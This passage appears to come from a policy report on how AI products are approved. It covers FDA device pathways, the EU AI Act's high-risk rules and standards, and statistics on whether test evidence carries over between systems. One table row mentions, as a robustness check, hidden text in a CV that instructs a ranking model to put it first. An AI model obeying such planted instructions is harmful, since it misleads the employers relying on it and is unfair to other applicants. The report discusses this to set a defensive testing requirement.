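The FDA puts each device into one of three risk classes. Class I contains low-risk products such as bandages, most of which need no review before sale. Class II is for moderate risk and class III for high risk. The maker of a device that needs review takes one of three routes:

- A 510(k), named after a section of the law, compares the new device with one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. *US regulatory considerations for low field magnetic resonance imaging systems* sets out what happens if the technology differs: the maker has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one, and that the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
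- A De Novo request is for a device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. By law, a new kind of device starts in class III however harmless it is, and the maker asks the FDA to move it down. The maker has to show that a set of controls is enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective.
- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. The maker has to prove safety and effectiveness with its own evidence, usually including clinical trials.

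About 99 per cent of the more than 155,000 devices that the FDA has let onto the market since 1976 came through the 510(k) pathway, according to *Beyond the 510(k)*. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, counted 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Of these, 877 had come through a 510(k), 22 through De Novo and two through premarket approval.

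One attraction is speed. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers 168 AI devices from 2024. The median review took 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 for a De Novo request, though only nine were De Novo. Individual reviews ranged from 23 to 887 days. None of the 168 went through premarket approval, for which FDA regulations allow 180 days, or longer if the maker adds major new data.

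### How one stroke detector created a device type

In September 2017 the company Viz.ai submitted a De Novo request for ContaCT, which checks brain scans for a blocked artery and alerts a stroke specialist. The FDA granted the request 137 days later and put ContaCT in class II. It also created a new device type called radiological computer aided triage and notification software.

The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) defines the type by its function, which is to notify a chosen group of doctors that an urgent scan is waiting. The software doesn't mark the original image or remove other scans from the queue, and doctors still read every scan in the usual way. These limits reduce the harm the software can do, because a scan it misses keeps its normal place in the queue.

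Any later device of this type has to meet the same special controls. Among other things, the maker has to:

- describe the algorithm, its inputs and outputs, and its known limitations
- test it on enough cases from each important group, such as patients with related diseases or scans from different machines, to estimate how well it works for each
- show that it provides effective triage, for example because doctors get to urgent scans sooner
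- warn users of situations in which it may fail

The order specifies in advance what makers have to show, and each maker has to show it for its own device. In that respect it resembles DO-333, the aviation standard for formal proofs. The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy or prescribe a kind of algorithm.

Later makers can skip the De Novo request and file a 510(k). CureMetrix did so with cmTriage, which sorts mammograms, and the FDA record lists ContaCT as the predicate. The two programs examine different organs in different kinds of image, but both are meant to alert doctors to urgent scans.

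### From one finding to eleven

Aidoc, an Israeli company, has obtained a series of clearances for devices of this type. In May 2025 the FDA (2025) took 24 days to clear one that looks for tears in the wall of the aorta. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* lists that submission as a Special 510(k), a shorter procedure for changes a company makes to its own device.

Aidoc then used the aortic device as the predicate for a much broader one, which the FDA (2026) cleared on 7 January 2026. It checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for 11 problems, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and injuries to the spleen. Aidoc built both devices by fine-tuning a foundation model and then locking the result. The new device only raises flags and shows preview images, which is presumably why the FDA doesn't count it as generative AI.

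Aidoc tested the device on 1,769 stored scans from six US sites, and three senior radiologists decided what each scan showed. For each finding, there were 280 test cases, about half of which had it. Depending on the finding, the device flagged 94 to 99.3 per cent of the cases with it and correctly left 95.7 to 99.3 per cent of those without it unflagged.

These are good results, but real patients rarely have a 50 per cent chance of appendicitis. If one scan in 100 shows it, 10,000 scans contain 100 cases. At the accuracy Aidoc measured, the device would flag about 98 of those cases and about 218 scans of people without appendicitis, so fewer than a third of its alerts would be right.

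False alarms also add up across findings. If the 11 checks erred independently, about 24 per cent of scans with none of the problems would get at least one false flag. The true figure could be well below that, since the errors may overlap and Aidoc's test may have included unusually difficult scans. The public summary gives accuracy only for each finding separately, even though a radiologist must handle all the alerts together.

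Aidoc didn't measure whether doctors treated anyone sooner. It reported that an alert took 45 seconds on average to arrive, against a processing time of 10.7 seconds for the aortic device, and argued that the two offered a similar benefit. The 510(k) therefore lets Aidoc borrow the idea that early alerts help, while it still has to test the accuracy of its own software. (The summary also shows how much makers reuse from one submission to the next. In its conclusion, Aidoc describes both devices as looking for pulmonary embolism, which neither does.)

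The clearance doesn't cover the foundation model, so Aidoc needed a separate one from the FDA for a version that looks for four other problems, including collapsed lungs and shoulder fractures. An established device type doesn't guarantee a quick review either. Review took 112 days for the device with 11 findings, according to the FDA database, and 285 days for a different Aidoc triage device, according to another FDA record. In May 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a third device in 23 days.

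### When the predicate works differently

A predicate doesn't have to use AI. Almarie and colleagues found that the 510(k) devices of 2024 relied on 141 different predicates, about a third of which weren't on the FDA's AI list. The legal test allows this because it concerns the device's intended use and the questions raised by any difference from the predicate. If an older program flagged bleeding by fixed rules and a new one uses a neural network, the main question may still be how often the new program misses a bleed.

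Critics worry about predicate creep, in which each device differs a little from the one before until the latest has little in common with the first. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* adds that a successful comparison shows only that the new device is about as good as its predicate, which may itself be flawed. It cites an estimate that about 4.3 per cent of devices rely on a predicate that its maker has recalled. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a study of products for intensive care, found that most differences from the predicate were small, but that a few devices, including a version of Aidoc's BriefCase, had predicates for different conditions, body parts and kinds of image.

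Special controls address part of this criticism. Aidoc couldn't rely on ContaCT's accuracy and had to test its own device for every finding. The criticism is stronger when nobody in the chain has tested for the underlying benefit, such as better treatment from faster alerts.

### Medical devices in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the product's intended purpose. The regulation sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible damage.

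For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) must assess the maker's quality system and technical documentation before the product can carry the CE mark. The EU has no direct counterpart to the 510(k), although a maker can use clinical data from an equivalent device if it has enough access to that device's data.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would put some software in lower classes and end the fixed five-year limit on certificates.

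Europe has already approved a kind of product that the FDA hasn't. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an article on AI in medicine, describes Prof. Valmed, which in 2025 became the first language model product with a CE mark as a class IIb device. It uses a version of ChatGPT to search a curated collection of guidelines and published research. Windecker and colleagues point out that the EU has no dedicated public list of AI medical devices, which makes it hard to know how many others are on sale there.

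### How much evidence the public can see

The FDA's list had 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. About three-quarters are for radiology.

Estimates of how many devices have clinical evidence vary widely. Windecker and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for their 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56 per cent). Another 24 per cent of the summaries stated that there had been no such study, and the rest didn't mention whether there had been one. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised trials. The summaries often didn't describe the study design, but where they did, most studies used existing data, as Aidoc's did.

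Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) applied a much stricter standard in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They looked for registered clinical trials linked to each AI device authorised by 5 December 2025 and found them for 34 devices, or 2.5 per cent. Twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had been tested in a trial that measured patient outcomes, such as survival or major complications.

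The first figure includes tests on stored scans, while the second mostly leaves them out. The second probably also undercounts all research, because Abulibdeh and colleagues took trial numbers from FDA summary pages and could miss a trial that the summary didn't mention. The FDA may also have seen evidence that the maker never published.

Not every device needs a trial that measures patient survival. For software that measures the size of an organ, a comparison with expert measurements may be enough. A lack of evidence about patient outcomes is more worrying for triage software, because its purpose is to get patients treated sooner.

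### Recalls and when they happen

Recalls include corrections, such as software fixes, as well as withdrawals. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3 per cent). About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation.

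The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" these numbers. The study also counted each recall of each device separately, so a few devices with many recalls strongly influence the timing.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the 903 devices in Windecker's data. Makers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent for devices with one. This difference shrinks after adjustment for other characteristics, so it supports Lee and colleagues less strongly than it first appears to. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty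 overlapped almost completely.

Hardware probably explains part of the difference. Makers recalled 12.1 per cent of the devices that combined software with hardware, and 2.1 per cent of the software-only devices. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for hardware. Some of the recalls they counted concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which may have been unrelated to the AI.

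Neither study can show that missing evidence causes recalls. A low recall rate also doesn't prove that devices work well, because a hospital may never notice that its software misses one case in ten.

Ren and colleagues also found that the most common problem reported among the 43 recalled devices was with how people used them, including failure to use the software as the maker expected. This affected 12 devices. Reviewers assess a device for its intended use, but they can't make anyone use it that way.

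### A product that can answer almost anything

Aidoc could test its device because the intended use is a list of 11 findings. Nobody can write such a list for a chatbot that answers any medical question. At 280 cases per condition, a maker would need 280,000 cases to test 1,000 conditions, and these still wouldn't cover all the ways a patient might describe a symptom.

A narrow claim doesn't fully solve the problem, because a generative product may go beyond it. In its 2024 paper, the FDA gives the example of software that summarises a patient's conversation with a doctor. If the software adds a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned, it is no longer just summarising. The agency also thought a generative device would often fail the 510(k) comparison with a conventional one, because the technology would raise different safety questions. The first such devices may therefore need De Novo requests,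 and the special controls the FDA writes for them could include monitoring after sale.

One response is to restrict the product. The FDA suggests controlling what users can enter, checking outputs and using models limited to one topic. This may suit a tool that drafts radiology reports. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had given breakthrough status to products that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary. The status is meant to speed up development and review. But these restrictions remove much of the appeal of a general medical assistant.

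The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI raises another possibility, a "competency-based assessment" modelled on the way doctors qualify. The maker would test the device on a sample of tasks, much as an examiner questions a medical student on only some diseases. This seems the only practical way to assess a very broad product before sale. But good results on the sample are much weaker evidence of how a model will handle other tasks than they are for a doctor. Examiners have long experience of what a pass means for doctors, who have also spent years in supervised practice.

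The agency is also trying to learn from devices in use through its TEMPO pilot, which lets selected companies collect data from patients without the authorisation usually required before sale. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

None of this applies to products whose makers claim no medical purpose. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work. General chatbots are also currently outside the FDA's oversight, although nearly a quarter of language model users in one study cited by MedTech Dive had used them for help with their mental health.

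## Assessing each high-risk system under the EU AI Act

Medical law applies only to products with a medical purpose, but the AI Act covers almost every sector, so its drafters had to define AI. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed three groups of techniques in an annex: machine learning; methods based on logic and stored knowledge, such as expert systems; and statistical, search and optimisation methods. Software that used any of them to produce predictions, decisions or similar outputs would count as AI, and the Commission could update the list.

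The list only determined which systems the law covered. It did not approve the listed techniques or prohibit others. It was too broad even for that purpose, since "statistical approaches" could include a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales. Parliament and the member states dropped the annex containing the list. The final definition depends mainly on whether a system infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs.

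Like the proposal, the final act ties most obligations to what a system is for. It bans a few uses and sets its heaviest duties for those it calls high-risk. A company therefore has a long list of obligations if it uses a neural network to rank job applicants, but very few if it uses the same network to rank films.

### Why CV ranking counts as high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

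The CV-ranking service from the first section falls under the second route, because Annex III names systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. There are exceptions for systems that have little influence on a decision, which might cover a program that only converts CVs into a common format. But these exceptions never cover a system that profiles people, which includes using personal data to predict how well they will work. The rules therefore apply to the CV company even if a recruiter makes the final choice, and regardless of which model it uses.

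A company that claims an exception must document its reasons and register the system in a public EU database. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 removed the summary of those reasons from the database entry. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but a rejected applicant can't look it up.

### What the company has to know about the model inside

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself. The CV company didn't train the language model it uses, but it needs to know something about the model to meet each requirement.

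| Requirement | What the CV company has to do | What it needs to know about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Work out how a bad ranking could harm applicants, and reduce the risk | Known faults, such as dropped negatives or a bias towards certain names |
| Data (Article 10) | Check its own training and test data for gaps and bias | What data the developer used, as far as it will say |
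| Technical file (Article 11) | Describe how it built and tested the service | The exact version, and any changes made to it |
| Logs (Article 12) | Record events automatically so that people can trace problems | Which version produced each ranking |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell employers how accurate the service is and where it may fail | Languages and kinds of document the model handles badly |
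| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let recruiters understand and override a ranking | Whether the model's stated reasons reflect how it reached the score |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Test the rankings and protect the service from manipulation | Whether hidden text in a CV can instruct the model to rank it first |

The company can find some of this out by testing. For the rest, it relies on the model's supplier, and the two must have a written agreement about information and access.

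Article 10 is the most awkward to apply. If the company fine-tunes the model on ten years of hiring decisions, it has to examine those decisions for bias, and past recruiters may well have favoured some groups. It is less clear how far the article applies to the data the supplier used to train the original model. The company usually can't inspect that data, so in practice it will have to rely on testing the finished service.

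Testing for bias may require sensitive information. To find out whether the service ranks applicants from one ethnic group lower than equally qualified applicants from another, the company needs to know or estimate their ethnicity. The act allows the company to use this information if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. The company must protect the information and delete it after correcting the bias.

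### From the technical file to monitoring

The technical file has to describe any pre-trained model the company used and how it integrated or modified that model. Small companies can use a simplified form. The company also needs a quality management system under Article 17, with written procedures for tasks such as testing, handling data and reporting incidents.

The company then carries out the conformity assessment. For hiring systems, Article 43 requires internal control, meaning the company assesses itself. It checks that its quality system meets Article 17, that the technical file shows compliance with Articles 9 to 15, and that it developed the service as the file describes. Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the service goes on sale. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can currently require an outside assessor.

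If the company is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the service in the public database. It must keep the file for ten years.

After that, the company has to monitor how the service performs. The 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan, so each company can design its own. The Commission still has to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The company must report serious incidents, which can include breaches of anti-discrimination law. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

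National authorities can demand the file, and can take the service off the market if it breaks the rules. Equality bodies, which know more about discrimination than most product inspectors, can request the documents through these authorities. If the model's developer sold its own CV-ranking service, the Commission's AI Office would supervise that service instead.

### How harmonised standards bring back advance approval

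The act often lets the company decide what is good enough. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. A harmonised standard could settle part of this question for every company, perhaps by specifying how to measure accuracy or which groups of applicants to compare.

European standards bodies write these documents, and the Commission reviews each one before citing it, as the Commission explained in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. Companies that follow a cited standard get the presumption of compliance, so the standard works as a kind of advance approval for a method, much as DO-333 does for formal proof.

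Standards can also remove the need for an outside assessor. The maker of a biometric system may do its own assessment if it has fully applied harmonised standards for all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Some product laws offer makers a similar choice. Under the 2026 regulation, makers keep that choice when they add AI to the product, provided they also follow standards covering all those requirements.

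Complying with other laws can also count toward complying with the AI Act. For example, if a high-risk system meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, authorities must accept that it also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### One cited standard so far

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, received the request in May 2023 and missed the first deadline of April 2025. The Commission extended the deadline to August 2025, and they missed that too.

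In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up the work by letting some AI standards skip the final formal vote. If national members support a draft at the earlier enquiry stage, the bodies can publish it and address any comments in the next version. Companies may therefore rely on a standard that its own reviewers have already asked to change, which makes the Commission's review before citation more important than usual.

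The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development in October. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the responsible committee has published 18 standards and has 35 in preparation. Most of the published ones have no legal effect under the act.

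CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect in claiming that it "changes everything". The standard gives companies a clearer way to meet Article 17, but it concerns how a company runs itself, much like the appraisals in the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot. The CV company still has to choose and defend its own methods for showing that its rankings are accurate and fair. There won't be a standard for the language model inside its system soon either, since the Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026.

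How these bodies work is also controversial. Companies and other interested parties negotiate the standards in committees that outsiders find hard to follow, and the results can determine what counts as legal compliance. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

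### New dates for the high-risk rules

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk obligations because standards were missing and the setting up of national authorities was delayed. The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for all Annex III uses, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when standards and other support were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the standards may not be ready by then. If they aren't, the CV company would have to comply without a presumption of conformity. The Commission can fill a gap by adopting common specifications, which have the same legal effect as a cited standard.

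The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The CV company could therefore launch in November 2027 and postpone most of its obligations as long as it made no significant design changes. This may give companies a reason to put off improvements, though a company whose system uses a language model will probably want to replace the model fairly soon.

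Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. In her view, the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only given itself more time. She has a point about the requirements, which the regulation left largely intact. But the extra time is valuable if CEN and CENELEC use it to finish the standards, since much of the burden comes from not knowing what will be enough to comply.

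### Medical devices and aircraft

Annex I has two sections, and the difference between them affects the other products in this report. Medical devices are in Section A, so the AI Act applies to them directly, alongside the Medical Device Regulation. The tool that drafts radiology reports would probably be in class IIa or higher. It would then need assessment by a notified body, which would also make it a high-risk AI system. The same body would check both sets of requirements in a single assessment, and the maker could run one quality system for both laws.

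The 2026 regulation kept medical devices in Section A, but it requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where makers can skip an AI Act requirement because a product law already gives at least equal protection. It isn't yet clear how many requirements this will remove. Medical law already requires risk management and clinical evidence, for instance, but covers bias in training data less fully.

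The regulation also lets existing notified bodies assess AI under certain conditions before they have a separate designation under the AI Act. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe this temporary power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the high-risk rules for medical devices begin. It would then help makers who want an early assessment but not those who wait for the deadline.

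Aviation is in Section B, where the AI Act's requirements don't apply directly, but the Commission must take them into account when it makes rules under aviation law. EASA's 2025 proposal on AI is part of that work, and a manufacturer of a visual landing system will deal with EASA under aviation procedures. The amendment kept this arrangement and closed a gap by extending the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the EU's aviation safety regulation. It also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, after complaints about overlapping rules.

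The mechanic's assistant is probably outside the high-risk category, because it isn't part of an aircraft and Annex III doesn't mention aircraft maintenance. Aviation law still applies to the company that uses it. The assistant could do more damage than many systems covered by Annex III. Listing uses has this weakness because a regulator has to think of each one in advance, and the 2021 proposal's list of techniques had a similar problem.

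### A trial self-assessment

A self-assessment from January 2026 gives some idea of the work involved. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) examined software for an art installation that films viewers' faces and changes its story according to whether they seem angry, afraid, calm or surprised. They used a detailed questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, but assessed only two of its six dimensions, reliability and fairness, partly for lack of time.

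The original software was no longer maintained, so the researchers rebuilt its model. It recognised the right emotion about 54 per cent of the time. Further tests found a problem that the accuracy figure alone didn't show. The model's average confidence was only 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that a model with no information would give each of the four emotions. The low confidence may have been partly a side effect of the old training method, which didn't teach the model to produce meaningful probabilities.

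The researchers also had no information on the age, sex or race of the people in the images, so they couldn't test for fairness. They used other software to estimate these, added a third collection of faces and trained a much larger model. Accuracy rose to 68 per cent, above their minimum of 60, although they measured it on a different set of images. Average confidence rose to 79 per cent, which they counted as an improvement. But a model that is 79 per cent confident and right 68 per cent of the time is overconfident.

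Accuracy differed by less than 4 percentage points between men and women and by about 8 between racial groups, but it was only 46 per cent for people over 70. The researchers couldn't find more images of older people and didn't consider them the installation's main audience, so they recorded the gap as a known limitation and passed the system on fairness.

They don't report how many hours the work took or what it cost. It involved rebuilding and retraining a model and labelling more than 23,000 images, for two dimensions of a small system they had already studied. The CV company would find this harder, because it can't rebuild someone else's language model.

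The exercise improved the software, but it couldn't show that the system complies with the AI Act. Fraunhofer's questionnaire isn't a harmonised standard, and Autischer and colleagues explain that a maker would also need a quality management system, a monitoring plan and a formal conformity assessment. The act treats emotion recognition as a biometric use, so the maker of such a system can choose self-assessment only after applying standards that don't exist yet. If the rules start to apply before those standards exist, a commercial version would need assessment by a notified body.

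### Should someone outside the company check?

The trial also illustrates the usual criticism of self-assessment, since the people who built the system chose the tests and decided which gaps were acceptable. Their judgement about older viewers may be reasonable for an art installation, and they published it. A company that sells a hiring service has money at stake and doesn't have to publish its file. Applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, so they are unlikely to notice a fault that the company has missed or excused.

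The main reply is that there aren't enough qualified people to check everything. The act's recitals cite existing certifiers' limited experience as a reason to limit outside assessment, at first, mostly to regulated products and biometrics. The EU had a similar problem with medical devices in 2023, when it had to extend the deadlines in its Medical Device Regulation, largely because notified bodies couldn't assess all the products in time.

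Assessors also need expertise in particular kinds of AI. A new Annex XIV brings a list of techniques back into the act, with separate codes for symbolic AI, several kinds of machine learning, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body applying for designation must say which codes it wants to cover. To assess the radiology tool, it would need a code for medical devices and one for generative AI. Unlike the 2021 list, this one leads to a form of advance approval of assessors.

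Without standards, an outside body too would have to decide for itself how accurate a CV-ranking service should be, and two bodies might well disagree. But an outside body would have less reason than the company to set a target that is easy to meet.

The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring and most other Annex III uses. Article 43 requires it to consider first how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. To judge how well self-assessment works, it will need to know what companies' files contain. National authorities could find out by inspecting a random sample of those files each year, which would take far fewer assessors than checking every system before sale.

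## How much evidence carries over from one system to another

Advance approval assumes that what a regulator learns from one set of tests will still hold in products it hasn't seen. Limits on use and lists of conditions make that assumption safer, but they don't show how often it is true. Evidence on that comes partly from statistics and partly from cases in which people moved a model to a new setting and measured it again.

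### How many tests without a failure

Suppose the company behind the radiology tool wants to show that its language model drops a "not" in fewer than 1 in 10,000 reports. As with the runway images for a landing system, the chance of getting through *n* independent reports without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. For 95 per cent confidence, that chance has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/*p* reports when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The company therefore needs about 30,000 reports without a failure. If the model fails once, the company needs about 47,000 reports in total to support the same claim.

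*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends using the rule in reverse to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. After *n* operations without the complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/*n*, so a surgeon who has done 100 such operations can't rule out a risk of 3 per cent.

The limit applies only to the kind of case in the sample. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model fails once in 100,000 typed reports but once in 50 dictated ones. If the company tests it only on typed reports, it will probably pass. In a hospital where doctors dictate one report in ten, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 1 in 500. That is 20 times the limit the company thought it had established, although the model is the same and nobody made a mistake in the test.

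If the company had tested the two kinds of report separately, each hospital could calculate its failure rate from its mix of the two. But the test would need 30,000 reports of each kind, and someone would have to realise in advance that dictation mattered. European and American regulators avoided much of this problem with AIM-NASH, the liver biopsy program, by qualifying it for a narrow context of use.

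### Failures too rare to measure

For the most critical functions, testing can't establish the failure rate even in the first system. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once every 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

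They looked for ways around this, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. For one program from an earlier experiment, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testing is more practical for a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, it would take about 16 months. Flight controls, however, handle ten or more inputs a second.

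Another idea is to run two separately written programs, so that the system fails only if both fail at once. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can simply assume independence, and that tests can't confirm it at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to a company that multiplies the failure rates of two approved AI models because one checks the other.

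Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, takes a milder view in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that people can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

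The radiology tool has a much easier target. Its developer can run 30,000 tests, but still has to find out whether the results hold in another hospital.

### When shared testing saves money

Advance approval also has to be worth the cost. Let *S* be the cost of testing that several systems could share, *N* the number of systems, and *c* the cost of checking whether the assumptions hold in each one. Let *f* be the fraction of systems where they don't hold and the integrator has to repeat the testing at cost *S*.

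If every integrator tests separately, the total cost is *NS*. With advance approval it is *S* + *N*(*c* + *fS*). Advance approval is cheaper when

*c* + *fS* < *S*(*N* − 1)/*N*

Work that each system needs under either approach, such as flight tests, doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose there are 20 systems, with a shared cost of 100 and a checking cost of 10. Testing the systems separately costs 2,000.

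| Share of systems where the assumptions fail | Total cost with advance approval |
|---|---|
| 0% | 300 |
| 10% | 500 |
| 50% | 1,300 |
| 85% | 2,000 |
| 100% | 2,300 |

Advance approval saves money here as long as the assumptions fail in fewer than 85 per cent of the systems. The limit is this high because checks are cheap. If checking costs 60, it drops to 35 per cent. The limit also depends on the number of systems. With two systems and a checking cost of 10, it is 40 per cent, and with only one system advance approval can never save money. This fits the view of the BAE Systems director who thought reusable components might make sense with four or five very similar applications.

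The formula overstates the advantage of advance approval in two ways. First, a developer that wants approval for many uses may have to test more at the start than any single integrator would. Second, the formula leaves out failed assumptions that nobody notices, as happened with Ariane 5. Suppose the assumptions fail in two of the 20 systems, and integrators overlook a quarter of such failures. On average, 0.5 of the 20 systems will then go into use on evidence that doesn't apply to them. If the resulting accident would cost 5,000, the expected loss is 2,500, which is more than the cost of testing all 20 systems separately.

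### One mistake in twenty products

Sharing an approval also changes how failures are spread, but not the expected number of them. If an assessment has a 5 per cent chance of passing a model it should have rejected, the expected number of bad products among 20 is one, whether they have separate assessments or share one.

The variance, however, is *Nq*(1 − *q*) for *N* independent assessments and *N*²*q*(1 − *q*), which is *N* times as large, for one shared assessment. With separate assessments of 20 products, there is a 36 per cent chance that none is bad and about a 1 in 400 chance that five or more are. With one shared assessment, there is a 95 per cent chance that all 20 are fine and a 5 per cent chance that all 20 are bad.

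A regulator may reasonably prefer the separate mistakes. If one hospital's radiology tool fails, other hospitals can help with its scans, but not if their tools all have the same fault. But 20 products with the same fault produce more reports of it, and the developer may be able to fix it once for all of them. The savings can also pay for better shared testing. In the example where the assumptions fail in 10 per cent of systems, doubling the cost of the shared testing raises the total from 500 to 800, still far below 2,000. If the better testing halves *q*, it also halves the expected number of bad products.

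Separate assessments are rarely fully independent. Twenty integrators who test the same model with the same benchmark will tend to miss the same faults. If the correlation between any two assessments is *r*, the variance is *Nq*(1 − *q*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]. With twenty assessments, a correlation of only 0.2 makes the variance 4.8 times as large as it would be if they were independent. Regulators who want the protection of separate assessments therefore need assessors who use different methods.

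### The Epic sepsis model in different hospitals

Hospitals have learned a good deal about *f*, the share of systems where earlier evidence doesn't hold. Hundreds of them used a model developed by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. A hospital that relied on Epic's own figures for the model assumed that earlier evidence would hold in its own system, as an integrator does when it relies on a regulator's approval.

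The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model raised an alert for 18 per cent of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67 per cent. About one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

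Differences in method, as well as the change of hospital, contribute to the gap with Epic's figures. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis partly by billing codes, and its onset as the moment when doctors acted. His team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a doctor had intervened. He said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it answered a less useful question. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* also found that the accuracy of one health system's own model varied substantially with the definition.

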